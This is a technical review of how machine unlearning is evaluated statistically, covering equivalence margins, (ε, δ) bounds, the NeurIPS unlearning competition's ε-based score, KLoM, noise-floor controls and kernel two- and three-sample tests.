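The margin determines which unlearning methods pass, and there is no agreed way to set it. One approach is to derive it from the noise floor. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) does this in a study of SalUn, a method that updates only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. To test whether this choice of weights matters, the paper compares it with updating a random selection of the same size and with updating every weight.

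Their main measure was how often an attacker with five images of the forgotten class could recognise other images of that class from the model's internal representations. On CIFAR-10, this rate had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points across seeds, and they set the margin at ±5 points before testing. They argue that a smaller difference could not be distinguished from run-to-run noise and would not matter to an attacker.

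The three versions scored 93.2%, 93.9% and 93.6%, and each pair passed the equivalence test with p < 0.001. This shows that the versions match each other, but not that they match the retrained models, which scored 41.5%.

The first reason for the margin is weaker than it looks, because the standard deviation of 3 to 4 points describes individual runs, while the tests compared averages over ten classes and three seeds. Those averages varied by only 0.3 to 0.8 points across seeds, so the study could have detected differences much smaller than 5 points.

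A more basic objection is that noisier training would loosen the standard. If the margin were always 1.5 standard deviations, a developer whose retrained models vary by 0.5 points would have to come within 0.75 points of retraining, while one whose models vary by 3 points could be 4.5 points off. Developers could relax the standard by making training less stable. Jordan estimated that the real variation in accuracy between runs was about 16 times as large after 4 epochs of training as after 64.

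A noise-based margin has some justification, because noise can hide a difference. Suppose unlearned models are 0.5 points more accurate than retrained ones on average, and both groups are normally distributed with the same spread. Someone guessing which group a model came from, given only its accuracy, would at best be right 69% of the time if the standard deviation is 0.5 points, but only 52% of the time if it is 5. Such noise also makes the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning easier to satisfy, since it compares whole distributions and not just their averages.

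However, this protection depends on the observer. Someone who can inspect several models can average the noise away. Sarmasarkar and colleagues assume an observer who knows the initial weights and data order, and who therefore faces much less noise. Noise also doesn't reduce the average effect, so the unlearned models still get half a point more of the forget set right on average.

The better policy for most evaluations is to set the margin by its consequences and use the noise to decide how many runs are needed. The table shows roughly how many models each group needs for an 80% chance of passing a method whose true difference is zero, when the margin is 1 point:

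| Standard deviation between runs | Models needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 3 |
| 0.5 points | 6 |
| 1 point | 18 |
| 2 points | 70 |

With a fixed margin, noisier training means more work for the developer instead of an easier test. Habbati and colleagues in effect followed this policy on CIFAR-100, where the spread between classes was about 13 points. They kept the margin at ±5 and accepted that their main comparisons were inconclusive, even though the observed differences were under 2 points. They estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes instead of ten to reach a conclusion. A less noisy measure, based on training a simple classifier on the model's representations, did show equivalence.

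### Choosing a margin by its consequences

One way to judge a margin is to convert it into a number of examples. On a forget set of 1,000, a margin of 1 percentage point allows a method to get ten more examples right than retraining would. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the examples are and what someone could learn from them.

Another way to check the margin is to compare it with the gap between the original and retrained models. If the original model gets 100% of the forget set right and retrained models average 95%, training on those examples added 5 points, so a 1-point margin allows a fifth of that effect to remain. With a 5-point margin, the original model would be within tolerance before any unlearning. In the study by Khan and colleagues, where the gap was 18 to 21 points, a 5-point margin would allow about a quarter of the effect to remain.

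When a score has no natural unit, the margin can be based on its rating scale. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* used ±0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 because this was about half a category in its rating system. A margin set this way is easy to interpret and does not grow when the models become noisier.

The evaluator should fix the margin before seeing the results, whatever the reasoning behind it. Khan and colleagues show how to handle a near miss, although their threshold served a different purpose. They tested unlearning only where the original model's accuracy on the forget set was at least 0.15 above the retrained model's, a threshold they call "a design choice, not a statistical constant". They excluded one combination of model and question set with a gap of 0.14 instead of lowering the threshold. They also report how other thresholds would have affected the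 selection. A benchmark with a gap of 0.127 would have qualified at a threshold of 0.12, and the five combinations in their main study would have qualified at any threshold up to 0.18.

### From ε and δ to a range of losses

If a developer has promised a particular ε and δ, the tolerance for many metrics follows from the promise. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, work out the range for any loss that lies between 0 and a maximum B. They define the "deletion floor", Φ, as the expected loss of a retrained model on the deleted example. The name can mislead, because an unlearned model's loss may be lower than Φ as well as higher. If the method is (ε, δ)-unlearning, its expected loss L on that example satisfies

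L ≥ max{0, e^−ε(Φ − δB), B − e^ε(B − Φ) − δB}

L ≤ min{B, e^εΦ + δB, B − e^−ε(B − Φ − δB)}

The proof uses the fact that an expected loss equals the area under a curve that gives, for each t from 0 to B, the probability that the loss exceeds t. The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning limits each of these probabilities to e^ε times its value under retraining, plus δ. Integrating over t gives L ≤ e^εΦ + δB. Swapping the two distributions gives the matching lower bound, and repeating both steps for B minus the loss gives the other two bounds. Polat and colleagues also construct cases that reach each end of the range, so no narrower range would hold in general.

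For a loss between 0 and 1, with Φ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the lower end is 0.607 × (0.1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.055 and the upper end is 1.649 × 0.1 + 0.01 ≈ 0.175. A method with an expected loss of 0.3 or 0.02 therefore cannot meet the promise.

The theorem also covers error rates, which lie between 0 and 1. If retrained models misclassify 5% of the forget set on average, then ε = 0.18 with δ = 0 keeps the unlearned models' average error between about 4.2% and 6.0%, within 1 point of retraining. But δ = 0.01 allows a difference of up to 1 point even when ε is zero, so a δ that looks small as a probability may be large relative to the margin.

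Read in the other direction, the theorem turns an observed overshoot into a minimum ε. With δ = 0, raising the expected loss from Φ to a higher value τ requires

ε ≥ max{ln(τ/Φ), ln((B − Φ)/(B − τ))}

Going from 0.1 to 0.5 on a 0 to 1 scale requires an ε of at least ln 5, about 1.6. In Hsu and colleagues' experiment, the method that overshot had an error of 61.37%, against 9.47% for retraining. That gap would require an ε of at least about 1.87, if we treat those averages as exact.

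Staying within the range is necessary for equivalence but doesn't prove it. Polat and colleagues note that proof requires evidence about the whole distribution. Squared error has no maximum, so the evaluator also has to cap it at some value B, and the bounds then apply only to the capped loss. A larger B makes the bounds looser because it increases δB.

For neural networks, Φ is an estimate from a limited number of retrained models. If the estimate is 0.10 but the true value could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.12, the range in the example widens to about 0.04–0.21.

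### A different floor for each request

The deletion floor depends on what remains in the retain set. Polat and colleagues generated artificial datasets in which some examples belonged to families of near-duplicates, then deleted one member of a family. When no near-duplicates remained, the median loss on the deleted example after retraining was 0.326 times the original model's test error. It fell to 0.041 with one near-duplicate left and to 0.020 with 15 left. A single target such as "loss on deleted examples must exceed 0.2" would suit the case with no near-duplicates left but be badly wrong for the other two.

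They then predicted the formation energy of crystals from the Materials Project, a public database, using ridge regression. This kind of training has no randomness once the features are fixed, so one retrained model gives the floor exactly. For each of 200 deletions, they divided the loss after unlearning by the loss after retraining. They also applied the same measure to the original model with no unlearning at all:

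| Procedure | Median loss relative to retraining | Test error relative to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Random relabelling | 0.928 | 1.000 |
| Newton-style update | 0.934 | 1.000 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.081 | 1.083 |

An evaluator with a tolerance of ±10% would pass the first four rows, including the unchanged model. On this measure, three of the unlearning methods are at most 0.002 closer to retraining than the unchanged model is. Gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the deleted example, overshoots threefold and damages the model's other predictions.

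Such a test is uninformative because deleting one crystal barely changes the model. The median change in the prediction was about 0.005 electronvolts per atom, against a typical error of roughly 0.18. But a low floor doesn't always mean a small change. When Polat and colleagues used a model with more features and weaker regularisation, the median squared loss after retraining fell from 0.032 to 0.012, but the median change in the prediction tripled. Evaluators therefore need to measure both how far retraining moves the prediction and how accurate the prediction is afterwards. They also need to run the unchanged original model through the same test. If it passes, the tolerance is too wide for that metric to show whether a method has removed anything.

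## Comparing unlearned and retrained models example by example

Jordan's two images showed that a method can match retrained models' average accuracy without matching their accuracy on individual images. This mismatch can even occur on every forget example. Suppose retrained models classify half of the forget examples correctly 99% of the time and the other half 72% of the time. A method whose models get every example right 85.5% of the time has the same average, so its accuracy gap is zero. But its models make 14.5 times as many mistakes as retrained models on the easy half, and only about half as many on the hard half.

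Methods that raise the error on the forget set are prone to this because the developer doesn't know what loss each example would have in a retrained model, and so can't tell how far to raise it. *Attribute-to-Delete* calls this the "missing targets" problem. The paper tracked individual CIFAR-10 images while running SCRUB, a method that pushes the model's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. Different images reached the range typical of retrained models at different times, and many then overshot it, so no single stopping point suited them all.

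### The competition's test

To catch such mismatches, the organisers of the 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition compared unlearned and retrained models on one forget photograph at a time. In the full version of their test, Triantafillou and colleagues train N original models with different seeds, run the unlearning method on each, and train N retrained models. They then show a forget photograph to all 2N models and record each model's confidence p, the probability it gives to the correct age group. Confidences tend to bunch up near 1, so they convert each one to a logit:

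logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

This turns 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9, and makes the distribution closer to normal. Each photograph now has two lists of N numbers, one from the unlearned models and one from the retrained models.

The next step is an attack, a rule that guesses which list a number came from. A single-threshold attack picks one value and assigns every number above it to the list with the higher median. A double-threshold attack picks two values and assigns every number between them to the list whose distribution has the sharper peak.

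Using two thresholds helps when the groups differ in spread. If both groups are normally distributed with the same mean, and the retrained models' standard deviation is twice the unlearned models', the best single threshold classifies models correctly 58% of the time and the best pair 66%. Triantafillou and colleagues found that unlearning methods produced distributions of many shapes, and that one threshold could not separate some of them well. They used no more than two thresholds because more complicated rules might fit the particular models in the sample instead of a real difference between the groups.

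### From error rates to ε

An attack's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unlearned models that it labels "retrained", and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of retrained models that it labels "unlearned".

These rates give an estimate of ε because the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning covers every possible set of models, including the set that an attack labels "retrained". A share 1 − FNR of the retrained models falls in this set, and a share FPR of the unlearned models. The definition therefore requires 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Applying it to the models labelled "unlearned" gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · FNR + δ. Solving both for ε and taking the stricter result gives

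ε̂ = max{ ln[(1 − δ − FPR) / FNR], ln[(1 − δ − FNR) / FPR] }

For example, when δ = 0, an attack with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.6 gives a first term of ln(0.9/0.6) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 and a second term of ln(0.4/0.1) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The estimate is the larger of the two, 1.39. The attack labels 40% of the retrained models "retrained" but only 10% of the unlearned ones, a ratio of four to one. It guesses correctly only 65% of the time, so a fairly weak attack can produce a sizeable ε.

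A weak attack may miss a difference that a better one would find. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore try many thresholds and pairs of thresholds on each photograph and keep the largest ε. If an attack makes no errors, they set ε to infinity. If only one of the two error rates is zero, they discard the attack because they assume that more models would have produced a few errors of that kind.

The number of models also limits the estimate. With N models in each group, the smallest nonzero rate is 1/N, so the largest finite estimate at δ = 0 is ln(N − 1). This is 6.9 for 1,024 models and 2.2 for ten.

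### From ε to a forgetting score

The organisers convert each photograph's ε into points by sorting it into bins 0.5 wide:

points = 2 / 2ⁿ, where n = ⌊ε / 0.5⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. An ε below 0.5 scores one point, and each further bin halves the points, so the example with ε = 1.39 scores a quarter of a point. (The published formula omits the + 1, although the paper numbers its bins from 1. The omission doubles every score but doesn't change the rankings.) The forgetting score is the average over the forget set. The final score is the forgetting score multiplied by two ratios of the unlearned models' accuracy to the retrained models' accuracy, one on the retain set and one on the test set.

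The method with the accuracy gap of zero would do badly on this test. On the easy half of its forget set, the 14.5-to-1 ratio of mistakes means ε is at least 2.67, which gives at most 1/32 of a point. On the hard half, ε is at least 0.66, which gives at most half a point. Its forgetting score is the average of the two, so it is at most 0.27.

Triantafillou and colleagues considered using the largest ε in the forget set instead of an average, but rejected it as too pessimistic. They also found that it hardly distinguished the methods, many of which had similar worst cases. However, a method can have a good average and still fail badly on a few people's photographs. An evaluator concerned with privacy should also report the upper percentiles of ε.

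### What the competition found

The competition used N = 512. For a later analysis of seven leading entries, the organisers raised N to 1,024 and repeated the whole evaluation 20 times for most experiments. The models were 18-layer networks that sorted faces into ten age groups, and the forget set was about 2% of the training data.

The accuracy gap was a poor proxy for the forgetting score. It did identify the worst method, which was fine-tuning the original model on the retain set. Its models classified 93.6% of the forget set correctly, compared with 85.6% for retrained models, and it had the lowest forgetting score. But several other methods had similar accuracy gaps and very different forgetting scores.

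Triantafillou and colleagues also tried a simple membership inference attack based on each model's losses. Even with 500 unlearned and 500 retrained models, the confidence intervals were too wide to support strong claims about how the attack's results related to the forgetting score.

Several competition entries beat the existing methods. The entry with the highest forgetting score resets 99% of the weights and then retrains the network briefly. Its score also dropped the most when accuracy was factored in. The comparison is slightly uneven because the entrants developed their methods to raise this score. To compensate, the organisers tuned the existing methods on it too, scoring each setting ten times with 512 models. For a method with 27 settings, this took about 138,000 unlearning runs.

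The separate ε values also showed differences that a single score would not. Some photographs had an ε near the maximum for all twelve methods, while others were easy for all of them. But the two methods with the highest forgetting scores mostly had different hardest photographs. A developer who needs to remove particular people's photographs could use such results to choose between methods with similar overall scores.

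### Reusing models to save compute

In the full version, each of the E repetitions trains a fresh set of N original and N retrained models. Triantafillou and colleagues tested three cheaper schemes. "Reuse-N-N" trains one set of each and repeats only the unlearning. "Reuse-N-1" goes further and starts every unlearning run from the same original model. Bootstrapping trains a pool of K models of each kind and, for each repetition, draws N from the pool at random, allowing repeats. With N = 1,024, E = 20 and K = 8,192, the schemes need these numbers of models:

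| Scheme | Original models | Retrained models | Unlearning runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 20,480 | 20,480 | 20,480 |
| Bootstrapping | 8,192 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Reuse-N-N | 1,024 | 1,024 | 20,480 |
| Reuse-N-1 | 1 | 1,024 | 20,480 |

The competition used Reuse-N-1 with a single repetition. In the later comparison, this scheme underestimated the forgetting score of one leading entry, Fanchuan, which adds no noise to the weights and is the most deterministic of the methods. The other schemes gave similar scores and a stable ranking.

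Running a deterministic unlearning method 512 times on one original model would give 512 identical models. A narrow enough pair of thresholds around their shared logit would separate them perfectly from the retrained models, so ε would be infinite on every photograph, even if each original model led to a good draw from the retraining distribution. Lanyon and colleagues' finding that unlearning seeds cannot replace training seeds therefore applies to whole distributions as well as to averages.

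Reuse-N-N avoids this problem with a twentieth of the training the full version needs. But its error bars reflect only variation from the unlearning seed, because all 20 scores share the same original and retrained models. An evaluator can use the scheme to rank methods, but the 20 scores are not independent.

Bootstrapping came closer to the full version as the pool of models grew, but drawing more samples from the same pool did not help. Drawing 1,024 models with replacement from a pool of 1,024 yields only about 650 different models, so a small pool cannot replace new training runs.

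### KL divergence of margins

*Attribute-to-Delete* introduced a test that needs fewer models. KL divergence of margins (KLoM) uses 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models and compares their margins on each example. The margin measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class over the others. The calculation clips every margin to between −100 and 100, because some methods produce enormous values, and sorts the margins into 20 bins. If pᵢ is the share of retrained models in bin i and qᵢ the share of unlearned models, then

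KLoM = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

When a bin contains models from only one group, the formula would divide by zero or take the logarithm of zero, so the calculation gives the other group a share of 10⁻⁵. This caps the score at about ln(100,000) ≈ 11.5, which it reaches when all the retrained models are in one bin and all the unlearned models are in another.

The paper calculates KLoM for examples in the forget, retain and validation sets, and reports the 95th percentile for each set and an overall average. By this measure, earlier methods that adjust the model by gradient steps often did worse overall than leaving the original model unchanged. The paper's own method came much closer to retraining. It predicts what a retrained model would output for each example, then fine-tunes the original model towards those predictions.

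KLoM also avoids a flaw in an earlier test, U-LiRA, in which an attacker tries to tell examples that a model has unlearned from examples it never saw. A success rate of 50% counts as perfect unlearning, but the attacker can also do no better than 50% if unlearning destroys the model so that it gives the same output for everything. In one experiment, *Attribute-to-Delete* found that an overly aggressive method could get close to 50% by sacrificing about 20% of the model's validation accuracy. KLoM would penalise such a method because the model's outputs would differ from those of retrained models.

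KLoM is asymmetric, so it can understate some failures. It is about 0.83 when 10% of retrained models land in a bin that no unlearned model reaches and the groups otherwise match, but only about 0.11 when 10% of unlearned models land where no retrained model does. A method that goes badly wrong one time in ten could therefore look nearly perfect. The definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning limits both kinds of mismatch, and an evaluator can detect both by also calculating the divergence with the two groups swapped.

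The bins can also be too wide. If 20 equal bins cover −100 to 100 on the logit scale, each is 10 units wide, and the bin from 0 to 10 would hold every confidence from 50% to over 99.99%. It is safer to base the bin edges on the spread of the retrained models and fix them before looking at the unlearned ones. Kernel two-sample tests, such as those in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, need no bins.

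The score has no natural pass mark either. In one experiment, *Attribute-to-Delete* treated scores below 6 as reasonable but called that threshold arbitrary. The threshold is loose, because a score of 6 could mean that 58% of retrained models fall in a bin that no unlearned model reaches.

### How later studies use these comparisons

*Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) applies KLoM to gradient ascent. It uses the original design of 100 models in each group and treats a score close to zero as near-perfect unlearning.

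*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) compared standard training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. It used only ten models in each group and ten bins. Using SAM during unlearning reduced the average KLoM from 0.0973 to 0.0827. The improvement came from the retain and test sets. On the forget set, SAM did not bring the unlearned models closer to the retrained ones.

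The "KL divergence" reported in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) differs from KLoM. It compares the class probabilities of one unlearned model with those of one retrained model, averaged over the forget set. Even two retrained models would seldom score zero on this measure. If there are only two classes, and one retrained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 while another gives it 0.6, the divergence between them on that example is 0.23. KLoM instead measures whether the outputs of the unlearned models vary around the same values as those of the retrained models, and to the same extent.

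### Why identical distributions score above zero

With a limited number of models, both ε and KLoM come out above zero even for a perfect method, one whose unlearned models have exactly the same distribution as the retrained models. Both would be zero with unlimited models.

If seven of 100 retrained models and two of 100 unlearned models have logits below some threshold, the estimate with δ = 0 is ε = ln(0.07/0.02) ≈ 1.25. But even if the two distributions are identical, nine models in the tail will split 7–2 or 8–1, in either direction, about 17% of the time. An approximate 95% confidence interval for this ε runs from −0.3 to 2.8. An ε of 1.25 earns a quarter of a point in the competition's scoring, so a perfect method would lose three-quarters of the credit for that photograph by chance.

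The search for the strongest attack makes this worse, because it tries many thresholds and keeps whichever one happens to look best. Training more models doesn't solve the problem if δ is zero, since the search can still move further into the tail, where only a few models remain. For example, the chance that the four highest logits all come from the same group is about one in eight, whether each group has 100 models or 1,000. An attack that can assign that tail to either group could then place its threshold just below the first model from the other group, and ε would be at least ln 4.

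A δ above zero helps once there are enough models. With δ = 0.01 and 1,000 models in each group, a tail with seven models from one group and two from the other adds nothing to the estimate, because 0.007 is less than δ. Evaluators should therefore report δ together with N.

For KLoM, a short calculation gives the size of the bias. When two histograms are similar, their KL divergence is approximately

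½ · Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / πᵢ

where πᵢ is the true probability of bin i. If both groups have N models and the same distribution, the average of (pᵢ − qᵢ)² is 2πᵢ(1 − πᵢ)/N. Substituting this and adding up over k bins gives an expected score of

(k − 1) / N

This approximation works when each of the k bins contains a fair number of models. With five bins, a perfect method would score about 0.04 on average with 100 models in each group, and about 0.4 with ten. With 100 models, its 95th percentile score over examples would be about 0.09. Testing more examples does not reduce the bias, because the bias raises the score on every example.

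Nearly empty bins can add much more to an example's score. If one of 100 retrained models lands in a bin with no unlearned models, that bin adds about 0.06. With ten models in each group, it adds about 0.83.

These figures make Tang and Khanna's result hard to interpret. With ten models in each group and two well-filled bins, identical distributions would score about 0.1, which is roughly what both of their versions scored. This bias affects both versions, so it should partly cancel when they are compared. But the versions differ by only 0.0146, and if Tang and Khanna filled empty bins in the usual way, one extra stray model on about one image in 57 would produce that difference. All the images share the same few models, so a single unusual training run could affect the scores for many images. The scores do not show whether SAM brought the models closer to retraining or whether either version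 differs from retraining at all.

### The retrained-against-retrained control

To measure the noise floor, the evaluator retrains 2N models, uses N as the reference, and scores the other N as if an unlearning method had produced them. Everything else, including N, δ, the thresholds and the bins, must be the same as in the evaluation of the unlearning method, because the bias depends on all of them. Every evaluation that reports ε or KLoM should also report this control.

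Suppose a method has an average KLoM of 0.07 with 100 models in each group. If the control scores 0.06, the method is close to the best measurable result. If the control scores 0.01, most of the 0.07 comes from a real difference or an unlucky set of models.

Besides unlearning methods, *Attribute-to-Delete* uses KLoM to score full retraining and the original model with no unlearning. These two scores show the range between perfect unlearning and none, so an evaluator can see where each method falls within it.

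An evaluator with only 100 retrained models can split them into two groups of 50 and compare the groups as a control. The unlearned models should also be compared in groups of 50, because KLoM's bias is about twice as large with groups of 50 as with groups of 100. Averaging the control over many random splits makes it steadier, but the splits share the same 100 models, so their results are not independent.

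For ε, the evaluator should also use separate models to choose the attack and to measure its error rates. In the earlier example, the chosen threshold had seven retrained models and two unlearned ones below it. If the distributions are identical, 100 new models from each group would include, on average, about 4.5 per group below that threshold. The counts might be five and four, which gives an ε of 0.22 instead of 1.25.

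Triantafillou and colleagues tested this by using 1,024 models of each kind to choose the thresholds and another 1,024 to measure the error rates. Forgetting scores rose, as expected if the original attacks had partly fitted noise, but the rise was not severe and the ranking of methods did not change. Some of the rise may come from smoothing the logits of the second set of models, which was done so that a threshold would not produce an error rate of exactly zero. With far fewer models, choosing thresholds and measuring error rates on the same ones could have a much larger effect.

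The control is still needed when separate models are used. The fresh counts are noisy too, and the formula takes the larger of two estimates, so ε will still tend to come out slightly above zero for identical distributions. The evaluator should therefore split the control's held-out retrained models in the same way, using one part to choose the thresholds and the rest to measure the error rates. If that leaves too few models, the evaluator can swap the two parts, repeat the calculation and average the results.

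## When valid retraining recipes differ from each other

The distribution of retrained models depends on the training recipe. Retraining without the forget set but with twice the batch size or half as many steps gives models that follow a different distribution. An evaluator who compares them with models from the original recipe can therefore find a mismatch even though no trace of the forget set remains in either group. The noise floor doesn't account for this because it is calculated by comparing models from the same recipe.

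The strict solution is to accept only one recipe. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) retrains its language models by replaying the original training stream without the forget set, and bases its margin on how far apart two such retrainings are. This suits a developer who has promised to match that recipe. But someone who only wants to know whether deleted data still influences a model may not care whether the unlearned models resemble those retrained with one batch size or another.

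### Testing samples of models

In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs with a batch size of 128, and chose ten random images as the forget set. The classifiers were small enough for them to produce 5,000 with each procedure. The procedures included four simple unlearning methods and two alternative retraining recipes, one with five epochs and one with a batch size of 256. They split each set of 5,000 models into ten groups of 500 and ran every test ten times.

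A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that two groups come from the same distribution and rejects it if the groups differ too much. To allow for a chosen ε, Ribero and colleagues measure the difference with the hockey-stick divergence. If P is the distribution of unlearned models and Q the distribution of retrained ones, it is

HS(P‖Q) = max over R of [P(R) − e^ε · Q(R)]

This is the smallest δ for which one of the two inequalities in the definition of (ε, δ)-unlearning holds. Swapping P and Q gives the smallest δ for the other inequality. Suppose the maximum occurs for a set R that contains 30% of unlearned models and 20% of retrained ones. At ε = 0.1, the divergence is 0.30 − 1.105 × 0.20 ≈ 0.08, so δ must be at least about 0.08.

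To find R, the test represents each model as a point defined by ten numbers. It then uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are, to estimate how many times more likely each point is under one distribution than under the other. R is the set of points where this estimated ratio is at least e^ε.

A permutation test measures how much two groups from the same distribution would differ by chance. It pools the 1,000 models, then repeatedly shuffles the labels "unlearned" and "retrained" and recalculates the divergence. If the true labels give a larger divergence than 95% of the shuffles, the test rejects the hypothesis that both groups come from the same distribution.

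The table shows how many of the ten tests rejected each procedure. The last column gives the results of a three-sample test, which also uses the original models.

| Procedure | Two-sample, ε = 0 | Two-sample, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pruning neurons that respond to the forget set | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| SSD | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Random labelling | 10 | 0 | 0 |
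| Retraining with half the epochs | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Retraining with batch size 256 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

At ε = 0, the hockey-stick test rejected everything, including both alternative recipes. At ε = 0.1, it always rejected retraining with half the epochs but never rejected random labelling. Ribero and colleagues conclude that the test is statistically correct but not useful for checking whether a model still holds information about particular examples.

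The result for batch size is less certain than the one for epochs. With four rejections in ten, the true rejection rate could be from about 12% to 74%. The shuffles also limit false rejections to 5% only when the two distributions are identical, but the hypothesis at ε = 0.1 allows them to differ slightly. Suppose 52.4% of unlearned models and 47.6% of retrained ones score above some threshold. This difference is within the allowance, but a one-sided permutation test using only this threshold would reject about 45% of the time with 500 models in each group. The hockey-stick test chooses its region from the data, so its error rate may be quite different. Still, four rejections do not establish that the larger batch size moved the distribution by more than ε = 0.1.

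### Adding the original models to the comparison

Ribero and colleagues propose testing whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models or to the original ones. They use a test that Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues designed to determine which of two image generators produces samples closer to real data (*A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, 2015).

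The test measures distance by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarity within groups to similarity between them. For a kernel k,

MMD²(P, Q) = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2·E k(x, y)

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. The hypothesis is that the unlearned models are at least as close to the retrained models as to the original ones. The test statistic is

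z = [MMD²(unlearned, retrained) − MMD²(unlearned, original)] / standard error

A z above about 1.64 rejects the hypothesis at the 5% level. The errors in the two distances are correlated because both use the same unlearned models, and the standard error accounts for this. Bounliphone and colleagues found this test more powerful than one that splits the shared sample in two to make the distances independent.

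As intended, the three-sample test never rejected either alternative recipe. It also passed random labelling, but rejected fine-tuning, pruning and SSD every time. Ribero and colleagues warn that they used simplistic versions of the unlearning methods, so these results shouldn't be used to rank them.

Both alternative recipes, however, update the weights half as many times as the standard one. With the same number of epochs, doubling the batch size halves the number of updates. The experiment therefore doesn't include a recipe that trains for longer. Longer training often makes models more confident, even on images they haven't seen, and the original models are likely to be more confident on the forget set than retrained ones, so a longer recipe could move retrained models towards the original ones. If it moved them more than halfway, the test would tend to reject a valid recipe.

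### What a pass leaves open

A method can pass the three-sample test while leaving much of the forget set's influence intact. Suppose the original models average 0 on some measure, the retrained models average 10, and the groups otherwise have the same distribution. Unlearned models that average 6 would be closer to the retrained ones, even though 40% of the original difference remains.

How close an unlearned model appears to a retrained one also depends on the measurement. When Yong and colleagues tested SSD, it reduced accuracy on the removed class from 98.65% to zero, the same as retraining. But on the similarity of internal representations, its model scored 0.603, only about a tenth of the way from the original model's 0.580 to the held-out retrained model's 0.800. Yong and colleagues also fine-tuned unlearned models on a few forget examples and found that such mismatches in internal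 representations made the class easier to recover.

Even a badly damaged model can pass. Subtracting one squared distance from the other gives

E k(r, r′) − E k(o, o′) − 2·E k(u, r) + 2·E k(u, o)

where u, r and o stand for unlearned, retrained and original models. If the unlearned models are very far from both groups and the kernel is narrow, the last two terms are close to zero. The result then depends only on how tightly the other two groups cluster. Original models have trained on the forget set, so they will often agree on it more than retrained models do. That makes the difference negative, and the method passes no matter what it did to the model. A wider kernel makes this less likely, and Bounliphone and colleagues set the width from the typical distance between the groups. An accuracy check on the retain and test sets would catch most such models.

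As with any non-significant result, a pass may only mean that there were too few models. Low power also affected the two-sample experiments, where one of the four tests, based on a form of KL divergence, never rejected pruning, SSD or random labelling at ε = 0, although the other three always did. To get positive evidence, an evaluator can reverse the three-sample hypothesis, as in an equivalence test, and assume that the unlearned models are closer to the original models than to the retrained ones. This needs no extra training, since a z below about −1.64 rejects the reversed hypothesis.

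The test has little to measure if the original and retrained models almost coincide. By the triangle inequality, the two distances can't differ by more than the distance between the original and retrained models:

|MMD(unlearned, retrained) − MMD(unlearned, original)| ≤ MMD(retrained, original)

Removing ten images from about 45,000 may change a classifier very little. Ribero and colleagues' table of two-sample results has no row for the original models, so it doesn't show how large the change was. If the original models would also pass at ε = 0.1, that could explain why SSD and pruning nearly always passed the two-sample test but always failed the three-sample one.

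The normal approximation behind z also fails when all three distributions are the same. Evaluators should therefore run a two-sample test on the original and retrained models before using the three-sample test. They should also use different original models for the comparison than for unlearning, because the test assumes three independent samples.

### Matching some valid recipe

Ribero and colleagues suggest that it might be better to test the hypothesis that the unlearned models have the same distribution as models retrained from scratch with at least one recipe. This hypothesis is composite, meaning it covers many distributions, so rejecting it requires evidence against all of them. They say that finding a practical test for it is an open problem.

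Composite hypotheses are manageable when a formula describes every distribution they cover. To test whether data are normally distributed, for example, a statistician can estimate the mean and variance, then measure how far the data are from the normal distribution with those values. But no formula gives the distribution of models retrained with a batch size of 200. The evaluator would have to train many models to estimate it, then do the same for other batch sizes, learning rates and numbers of steps.

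The set of valid recipes also needs limits. If any procedure counts as valid, a developer could use the batch replacements that Thudi and colleagues described to imitate the effect of the deleted examples, and even the original model might then match a model retrained without those examples.

An evaluator can test an unlearning method against a short list of recipes by naming, say, four in advance, retraining enough models with each, and rejecting the method only if it fails a 5% test against all four. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because if the method matches one of the recipes, the chance of failing all four tests is at most the 5% chance of failing that one. But it takes four times as much retraining, and a method that matches an unlisted recipe may still fail. Matching retraining may also be unrealistic for some methods, since Ribero and colleagues cite a proof that gradient-based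 unlearning cannot achieve it in general without using the training history.

### Swapping the forget and test sets

*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) compares deleted examples with examples the model never saw, which avoids the need to choose a retraining recipe. It describes the evaluation as a game like those used to analyse cryptographic systems. The developer randomly splits the data into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the forget and test sets equal in size. The developer then trains a model on the retain and forget sets and unlearns the forget set. An attacker receives the unlearned model and examples from either the forget set or the test set, and guesses which set they came from.

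The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often they guess "forget set" when that is correct and how often they guess it when it is wrong. Tu and colleagues average this difference over all possible splits and take the absolute value. Their score, "unlearning quality", is 1 minus the largest advantage any efficient attacker can achieve.

Nobody can train models for every split, so the SWAP test uses only two. The second split exchanges the forget and test sets and leaves the retain set unchanged. Suppose the attacker is given a retrained model and labels a share a(F) of the first set and a share a(T) of the second as forgotten:

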